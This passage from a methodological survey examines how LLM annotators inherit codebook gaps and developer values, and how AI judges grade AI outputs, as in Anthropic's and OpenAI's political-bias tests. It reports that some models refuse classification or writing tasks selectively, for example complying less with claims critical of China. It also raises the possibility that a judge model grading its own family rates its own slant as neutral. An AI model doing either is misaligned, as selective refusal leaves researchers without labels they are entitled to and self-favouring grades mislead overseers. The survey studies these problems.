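A model that follows its codebook will also reproduce the codebook's gaps. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how protests affect an outcome such as the vote against a government. In their data, a peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1 and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violence by the protesters, but when the incomplete one omits this exclusion, both the experts and the model label violent events as protests.

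Each simulated study had model labels for 10,000 documents and used expert labels for 1,000 of them to correct the model's errors. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates were right on average, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the corrected estimates were still wrong even when the model made almost no errors of its own, because the expert labels had the same flaw.

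The settings imply a large error. Violent events make up about 25.7% of everything the annotators label as a protest, so the apparent effect of a protest is

0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5) ≈ −0.54.

The study would conclude that protests reduce the vote against the government, when peaceful ones in fact increase it. But this result depends on the strong assumption that the simulated annotators label every violent event as a protest, even those that fail the other conditions for being one. If they had wrongly included only violent events that met those other conditions, the same settings would have given an effect of about 0.95, close to the true value of 1.

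Human annotators also run into gaps in written definitions. One published codebook sorts politicians' statements about European Union summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. Tai and Li report that the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some questions in discussion without writing down the answers.

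### Auditing and repairing a codebook

Tai and Li use a model's errors to find gaps of this kind. Their audit starts with a *confusion matrix*, a table that sets the reference labels against the annotator's. They had Llama-3.3-70B label 172 of the summit statements. With the three categories for credit and blame merged into one, the matrix looks like this:

| | Llama: descriptive | Llama: credit or blame | Total |
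|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: descriptive | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Reference: credit or blame | 29 | 93 | 122 |
| Total | 70 | 102 | 172 |

Llama found most of the descriptive statements, but according to the reference labels, 29 of the 70 statements it labelled as descriptive assigned credit or blame. The next step is to read five to ten of the disagreements alongside the codebook. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the reference label may be wrong, or the codebook may have left open a question of substance that an expert on the subject would have to settle. Rewording the rule is the right remedy only if it is unclear or contradictory.

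In this case, two of the codebook's rules conflicted. The entry for descriptive statements included wishes about what Europe "must" or "should" do, but under the general guidance, leaders could take credit for future achievements. A prime minister's statement that Europe should adopt "the plan my government drafted" fits both rules. Tai and Li added two sentences to the entry. A "must" or "should" statement now counts as descriptive only if it credits nobody. It counts as credit claiming if it credits the speaker's own country, and as credit sharing if it credits the EU or its partners.

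They then tested both versions on 321 fresh statements, because a team that keeps testing on the same sample can overfit the codebook to it. F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for credit sharing and from 0.71 to 0.75 for credit claiming, and fell slightly for descriptive statements. As a rough guide, they suggest that a team fixing an error that affects 8% of a category needs about 100 fresh items from that category.

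Running a second model can help locate the fault. Gemma 4 labelled nine credit-sharing statements as descriptive, and Llama had made the same mistake on eight of them. This overlap suggests a problem with the codebook or the reference labels, but models with similar training share errors anyway, so someone still has to read the statements.

A revised definition that helps one model may not help another. The new rule for "must" and "should" did not improve Gemma's overall results on the fresh statements. Gemma's main error was treating jointly earned credit as the speaker's alone, so Tai and Li wrote a separate clarification to address it. The clarification raised Gemma's F1 for credit sharing by 0.04 but lowered Llama's F1 by 0.03 for credit sharing and by 0.05 for credit claiming. Wording that helps one model and harms another looks more like prompt tuning than a better definition. Having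 people apply both versions independently would be a stronger test, which Tai and Li suggest but did not run.

The repair worked better on new reports for the codebook on political violence. The codebook's entry for assassination had covered any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li added the requirement that someone had singled out the victim, and specified when to use "other". On the new reports, F1 for "other" rose by 0.11 with Llama and 0.05 with Gemma.

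Another weak category in the same codebook had inconsistent reference labels. Several reports described security forces destroying the hideouts or houses of suspected militants. Human coders labelled some of these as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on militants, while Llama labelled all six published examples as attacks on militants. Tai and Li left the category's rule alone, because rewording it to raise the score would have fitted the codebook to contradictory labels.

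## How a developer's values can reach the labels

Even a carefully revised codebook doesn't settle how to label every post, and where it doesn't, the model's labels may reflect a stance it acquired in training. The developer shapes that stance by choosing the training text, instructing the people who rate the model's answers, writing rules for its behaviour and rewarding some answers over others. The developer also decides what the model will refuse.

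Most studies of these choices measure a model's opinions, for example by asking it whether immigration should be restricted. An annotator model is asked a different question, such as whether a post calls for restricting immigration. It could answer that correctly whatever its own leaning, just as a committed voter can usually tell which side a speech is on. An effect on opinions is therefore a reason to test the labels, but it doesn't show whether they are affected too.

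### The route from training to label

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.6 in the text for initial training and 4.5 to 6.3 in one family's post-training data. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with the stances the models expressed. Most *base models* (models before post-training) already showed this pattern. Two language models sorted the documents into left and right. In a test on news articles, they found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. The study doesn't show that training on more left-leaning text changes how a model labels posts.

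The next influence is the people who rate a model's answers and how they interpret their instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, examined 350 chatbot conversations in which 123 people had judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels. Some raters had misread the task and marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others had marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without objecting, a case the instructions left open. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will reward it for following the raters' interpretation as well as the instructions themselves. Oesterling and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so the effect on the labels a model produces is an inference.

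There is direct evidence that a written policy can change labels. Developers describe how their models should behave in documents with names like "constitution" or "model spec". To imitate two such policies, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat content about weapons as safe in one run and content about drugs as safe in another. They then fitted rules to each set of labels. As expected, weapons no longer counted as a sign of danger in the first set of rules, and drugs no longer did in the second. These policies were in the prompt, where a researcher can read and change them, whereas a developer's own policy reaches the model largely through post-training.

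The evidence on post-training is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on questions from a US election survey. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. This seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, but both results can hold because a correlation across issues can be high even if a model leans only slightly, and post-training may turn a slight lean into a consistent one. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between the leanings of the open model OLMo and those of its two post-training datasets. However, the datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the study's 32 court cases, too few to support a firm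 conclusion.

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models that had heavy safety training with "uncensored" ones that had little. The safety-trained models labelled hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1%), and assigning them a political persona changed their labels less. This is some evidence against the idea that safety training makes annotation worse, but Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution that they compared models as deployed and did not isolate the effect of the training.

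A developer's values can affect the labels most simply through refusals, which leave items unlabelled. In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025), DeepSeek Chat answered 12.7% of the time in a classification test, while five other models, two of them also from DeepSeek, answered at least 99% of the time. The response rate alone doesn't show whether the cause was refusals, a filter or a technical fault. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write social media posts promoting various claims, suggests that refusals can depend on politics. Except for GLM 5.2, the Chinese-developed models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often when a well-grounded claim was critical of China than when it was benign. Labelling posts is a different task from writing them, but if an annotator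 model refused in the same pattern, a collection of posts about several governments would lose more criticism of China than of the others.

### Three patterns in Kotte's audit

Kotte's study directly measured the labels that Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5 produced on six tasks from a standard collection of tweets: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each model did each task with four prompts. One gave only the task, one added language about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, one described the model as a deterministic labelling function, and one allowed brief reasoning before the label.

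Zephyr applied the offensive label too rarely, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging only 3.1% of the others. Mistral and Qwen applied the hate-speech label too often. Qwen wrongly flagged 53.3% of the harmless tweets, and Mistral flagged slightly more. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) had already reported that Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 were excessively sensitive to hate speech.

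Zephyr was not consistently lenient, nor was Mistral consistently strict. On offensive language, Mistral leaned towards leniency, missing 31.2% and wrongly flagging 16.5%. On hate speech, Zephyr's errors ran in both directions and cancelled out. A team that checks a model on one harmful category therefore learns little about how it will label another.

All three models leaned towards neutral when labelling the tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets as opposed to abortion. The table shows the percentage that each model labelled as opposed.

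| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety and fairness | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Labelling function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Brief reasoning | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

With the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled 78 tweets as opposed, while people had labelled 189 that way. The models tended to use "none" instead, the label for tweets that take neither side. No prompt helped all three models. Brief reasoning moved Mistral ten points closer to the human figure and Qwen three points further away.

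Kotte interprets the patterns as social-desirability bias, a tendency to prefer the answer that sounds acceptable to the one that fits the text. This is plausible, but the study's design cannot isolate post-training as the cause, and the models are small and old. Some of the drift to neutral could come from poor reading. For example, a tweet that quotes scripture about the unborn opposes abortion only by implication, which a weak model may miss.

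### Changing the name on a text

If associations from training affect labels, changing the apparent speaker should change the label even when the rest of the text stays the same. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested this in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* by repeating a 2018 experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run with ten human coders. The experiment used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Each statement had five versions, one without a party name and four with a different party's name inserted after "We". Two OpenAI models and two Meta models labelled every version as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration.

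Naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points compared with naming no party, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7 points. Naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. The human coders had reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to the two centrist parties.

Using the party name is sometimes reasonable. "Modern and objective" is vague, and a historian interpreting it would consider who wrote it. But if a study used these labels to test whether the Freedom Party had softened its position, the results would partly reflect the models' existing associations with the party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the effect to the contexts in which party names appear in training text. If they are right, training text changed the labels, but they did not compare models trained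 on different text.

An author's nationality can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements. With no author given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models, and most in the Chinese one, DeepSeek Reasoner. Its ratings on international politics fell by 24 points. It rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. These ratings are closer to opinions than to labels, but they show why a team should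 hide authors' names unless the codebook needs them.

Other experiments change the annotator's stated identity. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) gave 17 models 5,000 comments in Bangla and changed only the line in the prompt describing the annotator, for example as a woman or a man. People had labelled one comment, which demands that someone called Papon "be beaten with shoes", as violence. Hasan and colleagues count it as bias if a model switches from "harassment" to "not hateful" when the annotator changes from male to female. They report widespread bias of this kind and unstable judgments generally.

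The test has two weaknesses. First, many of the models were poor at the task (GPT-4o Mini's F1 was 0.42 when the prompt told it to act as a politician), so some labels may have changed at random. Checking for this would require measuring how often a label changes when the same prompt is run twice. Second, a model can pass the test by giving the same slanted label under both identities.

Political personas give clearer results. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, detected more hate speech against the left when given a left-wing persona and more against the right when given a right-wing one. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that personality types also change hate-speech labels, so a change under a persona is not necessarily political. But random instability would not make the models detect more hate speech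 against whichever side their persona belongs to. A political stance can therefore change labels, at least when a researcher puts it in the prompt.

### Models from different developers

If developers' choices matter, their models should label the same text differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built over 1.3 million sentences from templates in which only the target group and a few phrases varied, and had seven systems score them for hate speech from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for hateful sentences about two of the 125 groups, for the six systems with published figures for both:

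| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The gap between the columns is more informative than the scores within each column, which mostly reflect how each system uses the scale. Mistral's service, for example, gives almost everything a high score. Every system scored the sentences about Christians higher, but the gap ranges from 0.03 to 0.40 and differs widely between OpenAI's two products. The prompts deliberately contained no definition of hate speech. Many platforms' rules protect religion but not political views, and a policy like that would produce a large gap like the one in OpenAI's moderation service. If that explains the gap, a study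 whose codebook covers political groups would get labels based on a policy that conflicts with its codebook.

The systems also differed on slurs. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service flagged slurs even in friendly sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Either approach could be right, depending on how the codebook treats slurs.

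More recent models look more alike on at least one political task. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared models' and humans' ratings of partisanship in 250 news segments. The ratings from Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human ratings (an R² of 0.82 to 0.84), although earlier research had reported different political leanings for these models. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 reached an R² of about 0.75. This is good evidence that a model's opinions need not make its labels less accurate, but it is not conclusive. R² is often calculated from a fitted line, and if it was here, a model could rate every segment a point too far to the left without lowering its R².

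The developer's country seems to matter most when the topic involves that country. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the developer's origin, the language of the question and the issue had roughly equal effects on models' opinions about tensions between the United States and China. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China when questioned in Mandarin. On other disputes, models from different developers tend to agree. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models posts by politicians from 23 countries. Most of the models supported the posts from Ukrainian groups and opposed those from Russia's ruling party.

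### Telling value bias from incompetence

A slanted set of labels can come from a model that reads badly, so the direction of the errors needs comparing with what plain confusion would produce. Suppose that a model labels 31% of the abortion tweets correctly and picks one of the three labels at random for the rest. The share it labels as opposed will be

0.31 × 67.5% + 0.69 × 33.3% ≈ 43.9%,

which is what Mistral and Qwen reported. Because most of the tweets were opposed, random errors mostly remove tweets from that category. But random guessing would also raise "in favour" and "none" equally, to about 28% each, whereas Kotte found that the labels shifted towards "none". Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern.

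Caution and partisanship could both explain the rest, and the way to separate them is to reverse the political side. A researcher takes hateful posts about the left, rewrites each one to attack the right in the same words, and has the model label both versions. If *L* is the share of attacks on the left that it labels as hateful and *R* is the share for the right, then

strictness = (*L* + *R*) / 2 and slant = *L* − *R*.

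A model that flags 70% of one set of items and 50% of another is as strict overall as one that flags 60% of each, but has a slant of 20 points. Guey and colleagues applied the same principle to opinions by presenting each proposition together with its reverse, so that a habit of agreeing with everything cancelled out. They found two models that were equally prone to agree, but one was neutral and the other was biased.

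Even matched posts will sometimes get different labels by chance, so the test needs a baseline. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measures how differently a model analyses legally equivalent scenarios about different countries, and compares this with control pairs. All seven models showed a larger disparity on the main pairs than on the controls, with the difference ranging from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B. Some of this gap arose because models refused to discuss one country but not the other. When the researchers left out pairs with a refusal or a rejected premise, the disparity in both Qwen3.5 models fell substantially.

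Reversing the two sides works only if the codebook treats them alike. Some definitions of hate speech give minorities extra protection, and under such a definition a model should label an attack on a minority differently from the same attack on a majority.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct way to find where a slant arose. If both label the same reversed pairs and only the post-trained version is slanted, post-training is the likely cause. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* made this comparison for survey answers, and the same design would work for labels. Base models follow instructions poorly, so they will make more errors of every kind. Researchers should therefore compare slant rather than accuracy, and put labelled examples in the prompt to show the base model what to do. The method is mostly limited to open models, since companies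 seldom release the base versions of their commercial ones.

If a warning about tone can remove an error, the error is more likely to be a misreading than a sign of the model's values. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, on 300 Chinese statements. Each statement had a formal version and an ironic one, which mocked a view by appearing to endorse it. The models' error rate was 10.9% on the formal versions and 23.5% on the ironic ones. Warning them about irony cut errors by 9.6 percentage points in the four models that received the warning. The human labels for the ironic versions were also less reliable, because outside annotators' majority labels agreed poorly with the reference labels (kappa = 0.30).

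A model's labels can also be slanted even when the model understands the text. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, found that Qwen2.5-7B labelled tweets as left-wing almost regardless of how people had labelled them. Yet the internal representations of the two models they examined placed left-wing, centrist and right-wing tweets roughly in order. A small correction to Qwen's output, fitted on a fifth of the labelled tweets, raised its accuracy from 44.9% to 65.9%. Qwen had evidently represented much of the difference between the tweets but not used it when choosing labels. This isn't necessarily value bias, since labelling a conservative tweet left-wing doesn't obviously favour the left. The model may just have tended to choose the word "left" or the first option in a list, which would be easy to check by changing the order and names of the labels.

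Many of the experiments on labels used models from 2024 or earlier, and several experiments on newer models measured opinions or written analysis rather than labels. It is therefore still unclear how strongly the values of 2026 frontier models affect their labels. To find out, a team using one of these models would have to run the reversed pairs on its own posts.

### Human annotators are biased too

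People have political leanings too, so a slanted model may still be an improvement on slanted human assistants. In the Austrian experiment, when the same statistical method was used for both, naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 points for models. The lower figure of 13.9 points comes from a more cautious method that doesn't adjust for differences between statements. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. Part of the difference may reflect the models' consistency, since random variation in people's labels would dilute the effect of a party name.

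The direction was the same in that experiment, but it isn't always. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 people with recorded traits such as age, religion and politics. They had Solar, a small open model, relabel every post while playing the person who had labelled it. For 1,950 pairings of an annotator trait with a target group, they compared annotators with the trait to those without it.

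People's labels differed significantly in 900 of the combinations, Solar's in only 65, and both in 36. For those 36, the researchers measured intensity on a scale from −1 (whenever the two groups disagree, those with the trait give the less hateful label) to +1 (they always give the more hateful one). The human and model intensities had a correlation of −0.105, so a group's bias barely predicted the bias of a model imitating it. When Solar played Christians, for example, it under-reported hate against bisexual people relative to its other personas, with an intensity of −0.84.

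Giorgi and colleagues measure differences between annotators, so a slant that Solar applied under every persona would count as no bias. The gap between 65 and 900 therefore shows that personas add little diversity, not that the model is less biased. When human annotators have different slants, their disagreements help the researcher see what is contested, and their slants partly cancel out. One model given a mix of personas provides much less of either benefit.

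The lack of diversity matters more across studies than within one. Suppose that ten teams each estimate how many posts are hostile to immigrants, and that the annotators' slant typically shifts a team's result by σ = 5 percentage points, up or down. If the slants of any two teams have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the average of *K* studies is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*).

If the ten studies' slants are unrelated (ρ = 0), their average is typically off by 1.6 points. Human teams are rarely that independent, because many recruit from the same platforms or universities. With ρ = 0.2, the typical error is 2.6 points. If all ten studies use the same model and it slants them equally (ρ = 1), the error is 5 points, and adding more such studies doesn't reduce it. Different codebooks and prompts would vary the slant somewhat, but the ten results would still agree closely, and a reader could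 easily mistake that agreement for successful replication.

Using a different model in each study would help only if the models' slants differ. Pairs of the five models that Oesterling and colleagues compared disagreed on 10–20% of safety labels, even within the same family, but models that often disagree can still share a slant. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had eleven models from five countries write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in what counted as neutral as model choice did. In 14.5% of the pairs, the supporting and opposing passages were not even-handed. These pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, where the imbalance ran in the same direction for all eleven models.

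## Model labels in the evaluation and training of AI systems

Developers also use annotator models to label the output of AI systems. The annotator might label a chatbot's reply "expresses honesty", "politically biased" or "better than the other reply". A model in this role is usually called a *grader* or *judge*. Often the same company trained both the judge and the chatbot, and sometimes they are the same model. A judge that shares a chatbot's slant will tend to label slanted replies as neutral.

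### Claude's labels for Claude's values

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which values Anthropic's chatbot Claude expresses in ordinary use. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about 90% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed conversations whose answers rested mainly on facts, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the chatbot expressed in each one, using one to four words per value.

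The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Strictly speaking, this isn't annotation, because the model could make up its own labels. But 3.5 Sonnet also used seven fixed labels, including "strong support" and "strong resistance", to classify how the chatbot had responded to the user's values in each conversation.

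To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations in the main sample, so six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had sent in as feedback. They accepted the extracted values 98.8% of the time (79 of 80) and the seven response labels 90.0% of the time. One rejection in 80 is compatible with a true rejection rate of almost 7%, and conversations that people send in as feedback may not be typical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test how well the reviewers agreed with one another.

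They warn that Claude "may be predisposed to find 'helpful' behavior" because its training emphasised helpfulness, but add that its familiarity with the principles behind the replies might equally make the extraction more accurate.

The prompt could have had the same effect as the training. Its first instruction was to look for places where the chatbot endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. In one published example, a user wants shorter titles for online listings of artificial chillies and fake desserts, and the extracted values are "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". A stricter prompt, which counted only values that the chatbot had stated outright, gave "none" for the same conversation. So the 23.4% depends a good deal on whether doing what the user asked counts as expressing a value, and switching to another company's model wouldn't have settled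 that question. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out ordinary helpfulness but kept it because it makes up so much of the system's behavior.

The reviewers found one systematic error. When a user asked for a persuasive social media post, 3.5 Sonnet often labelled the reply as strong support for the user's values, although the chatbot was only following instructions. The published share of strong support, 28.2%, is therefore probably too high.

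### Approving a label and assigning one

The reviewers were instructed to think of the values they would have listed, check that the extracted values covered them, and check that the annotator's reasoning didn't infer too much or too little. This is a sensible way to check open-ended labels, since two people will rarely pick the same words. But it only tests whether a label is defensible, and several different labels can be defensible for one reply. If 3.5 Sonnet had written "conciseness, commercial awareness" for the chilli listing, the reviewers might well have accepted that too, and the table of common values would have been different.

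Seeing the label and an argument for it before deciding also affects the reviewer. Beck found a reluctance to correct suggested labels, which may be worse here because a missing value is probably even easier to overlook than a wrong one.

A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a reviewer working blind, without seeing the model's label, would choose the same label for a share *a* of the items. On the remaining items, the reviewer accepts the model's label anyway with probability *t*. Then

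acceptance rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*.

An acceptance rate of 98.8% is consistent with different rates of blind agreement (*a*), depending on how often reviewers accept a label they wouldn't have chosen (*t*). Blind agreement could be 98.8% if *t* = 0, 88% if *t* = 90%, or 76% if *t* = 95%. The approval data can't distinguish these cases, but blind labelling measures *a* directly. For open-ended values, having both the reviewers and the model choose from a short list could make blind labelling practical. Huang and colleagues had already grouped their values into 26 mid-level clusters, which would have worked as such a list.

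*Media Bias Detector* (2025), a tool that tracks slant in news coverage, also preferred "validation over independent labeling" because people seldom agree well on the lean and tone of a whole article. Approval may be enough to establish that the tool's topics are reasonable and free of overt errors, which was the project's aim. But it hides how much people disagree, which anyone using the lean scores would want to know.

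### Two developers' tests of political bias

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching the same topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three criteria: whether both requests got equally deep and well-supported help (even-handedness), whether the replies acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

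The grader wasn't crudely favouring its own company's models, since it placed two rivals above them. However, Anthropic has trained its models since early 2024 towards written traits, including discussing politics "as objectively and fairly as possible". The company's idea of balance may therefore have shaped both Claude's replies and Claude's grades. The Claude models also ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not, so the scores don't compare the models alone.

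As a check, Anthropic had two other models grade some of the replies. The table shows how closely they matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a pair's even-handedness | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of scores for even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of scores for opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of scores for refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

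Much of the 92% agreement between the graders could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six even-handedness scores average 89.5%. If both graders passed that share of pairs at random, they would agree on 81% of them, so 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57.

The correlations compare the overall scores that each grader gave to the models. If they cover only the six models in the published comparison, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.98. With so few points, a single outlier can also produce most of the correlation. The outlier here was Llama 4, the model the graders disagreed about most.

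The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why Claude and GPT-5 graded some pairs of replies differently. GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, and Anthropic reviewed the differences by hand. Claude had failed some pairs that GPT-5 passed. In some of these, one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, for instance because it only said that the issue is complex. In others, both replies helped but one was clearly more persuasive. Anthropic suggests that the two graders gave different weight to parts of the same instructions. The codebook seems to have a gap here, since someone has to decide how large an imbalance may be before a pair fails. The grading methods may also account for part of the difference. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it gave to possible answers and GPT-5's from the answers it wrote, so the pass marks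 couldn't be matched exactly.

Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the choice of grader. This may be right for the top four models, which are nearly tied, but is hard to defend for Llama 4, which scored 66%.

There is little evidence from human graders that Claude's grades are right. Anthropic reports 85% agreement with human graders in a similar evaluation, and takes this to mean that models are more consistent than people. The figure appears to describe how often the human graders agreed with each other, in which case it isn't evidence that Claude's grades are right. There is no separate figure for how often Claude's grades matched theirs.

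OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored each reply on its own from 0 (no bias) to 1. The instructions cover five kinds of bias:

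- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a valid reason.

OpenAI wrote reference replies to illustrate objectivity and used them to check the grader while refining its instructions, though even these replies didn't score zero. The company gives no figure for the grader's agreement with people, and unlike Anthropic it reports no results from another developer's model. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models under test, and OpenAI found that the GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors. The improvement may be real, but a grader that rates its own style of writing as neutral would produce the same result.

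OpenAI also found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This is difficult to interpret without human checks of the grader on both kinds of question. The grader might detect one kind of slant more readily, or the liberal questions might be more provocative, since they were written separately from the conservative ones and not as mirror images of them.

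It also reports that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. By the formula for measured prevalence, a figure this low means that the grader raises almost no false alarms, but the grader could still miss many biased replies. If it misses half of them, the true figure could be up to 0.02%. The choice of denominator matters more, because if one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

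Critics have focused on what the tests measure. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* points out that there is no consensus on what counts as political bias in AI, and that a model which keeps to the facts can look biased when the facts favour one side. This problem affects both sets of grading instructions. Anthropic's grader looks for evidence of similar strength in both replies, so an accurate model could lose marks when the evidence is lopsided. OpenAI's grader penalises one-sidedness only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and must judge when that is the case. *Poli-Bias* argues that tests like these often miss subtler differences in wording, argument and the legal or moral standards a model applies.

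The developers' methods have changed only modestly since then. Anthropic had run its paired test by hand from February 2025, and the automated grader let it cover hundreds of political stances. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected one result, raising the share of Sonnet 4.5's replies that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. In June 2026, Anthropic released a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that still has a section on political even-handedness, as well as one on election integrity.

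### How far judges agree with people

*Poli-Bias* provides the blind comparison that both companies' posts lack. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and its second was GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. The study tested no other models from either family, so neither judge scored replies from a related model. For each pair of replies about two countries, the judge scored five kinds of unequal treatment from 0 to 3. Two people then scored 50 of the pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives weighted kappa, which counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

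| | All 50 pairs | Randomly chosen half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 with the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The right-hand column is the better guide to ordinary use because it covers the random pairs, whereas the researchers picked the other half for maximal disagreement. On the random pairs, the two judges perform almost equally well and are not far behind the people. The gap between the judges is wider on the pairs picked for disagreement. But with 25 random pairs and two annotators, small differences mean little.

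The judges also used the scale differently. GLM-4.7's total scores, out of a possible 15, were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's for every model. This gap is about as large as the biggest effect in the study, 2.11 points for Qwen3.5 122B, so scores from different judges can't be compared with each other. Comparisons within a single judge's scores depended much less on the choice of judge. The judges ranked the seven models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93), and their scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons.

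A judge model might also have views about the countries, so the researchers hid the country names and had Claude score the replies again. The scores hardly changed, moving only slightly more than when Claude rescored the original replies. Researchers could also hide party names in a test of political bias, although the policies would often reveal the party.

### Benchmarks that a model has filtered

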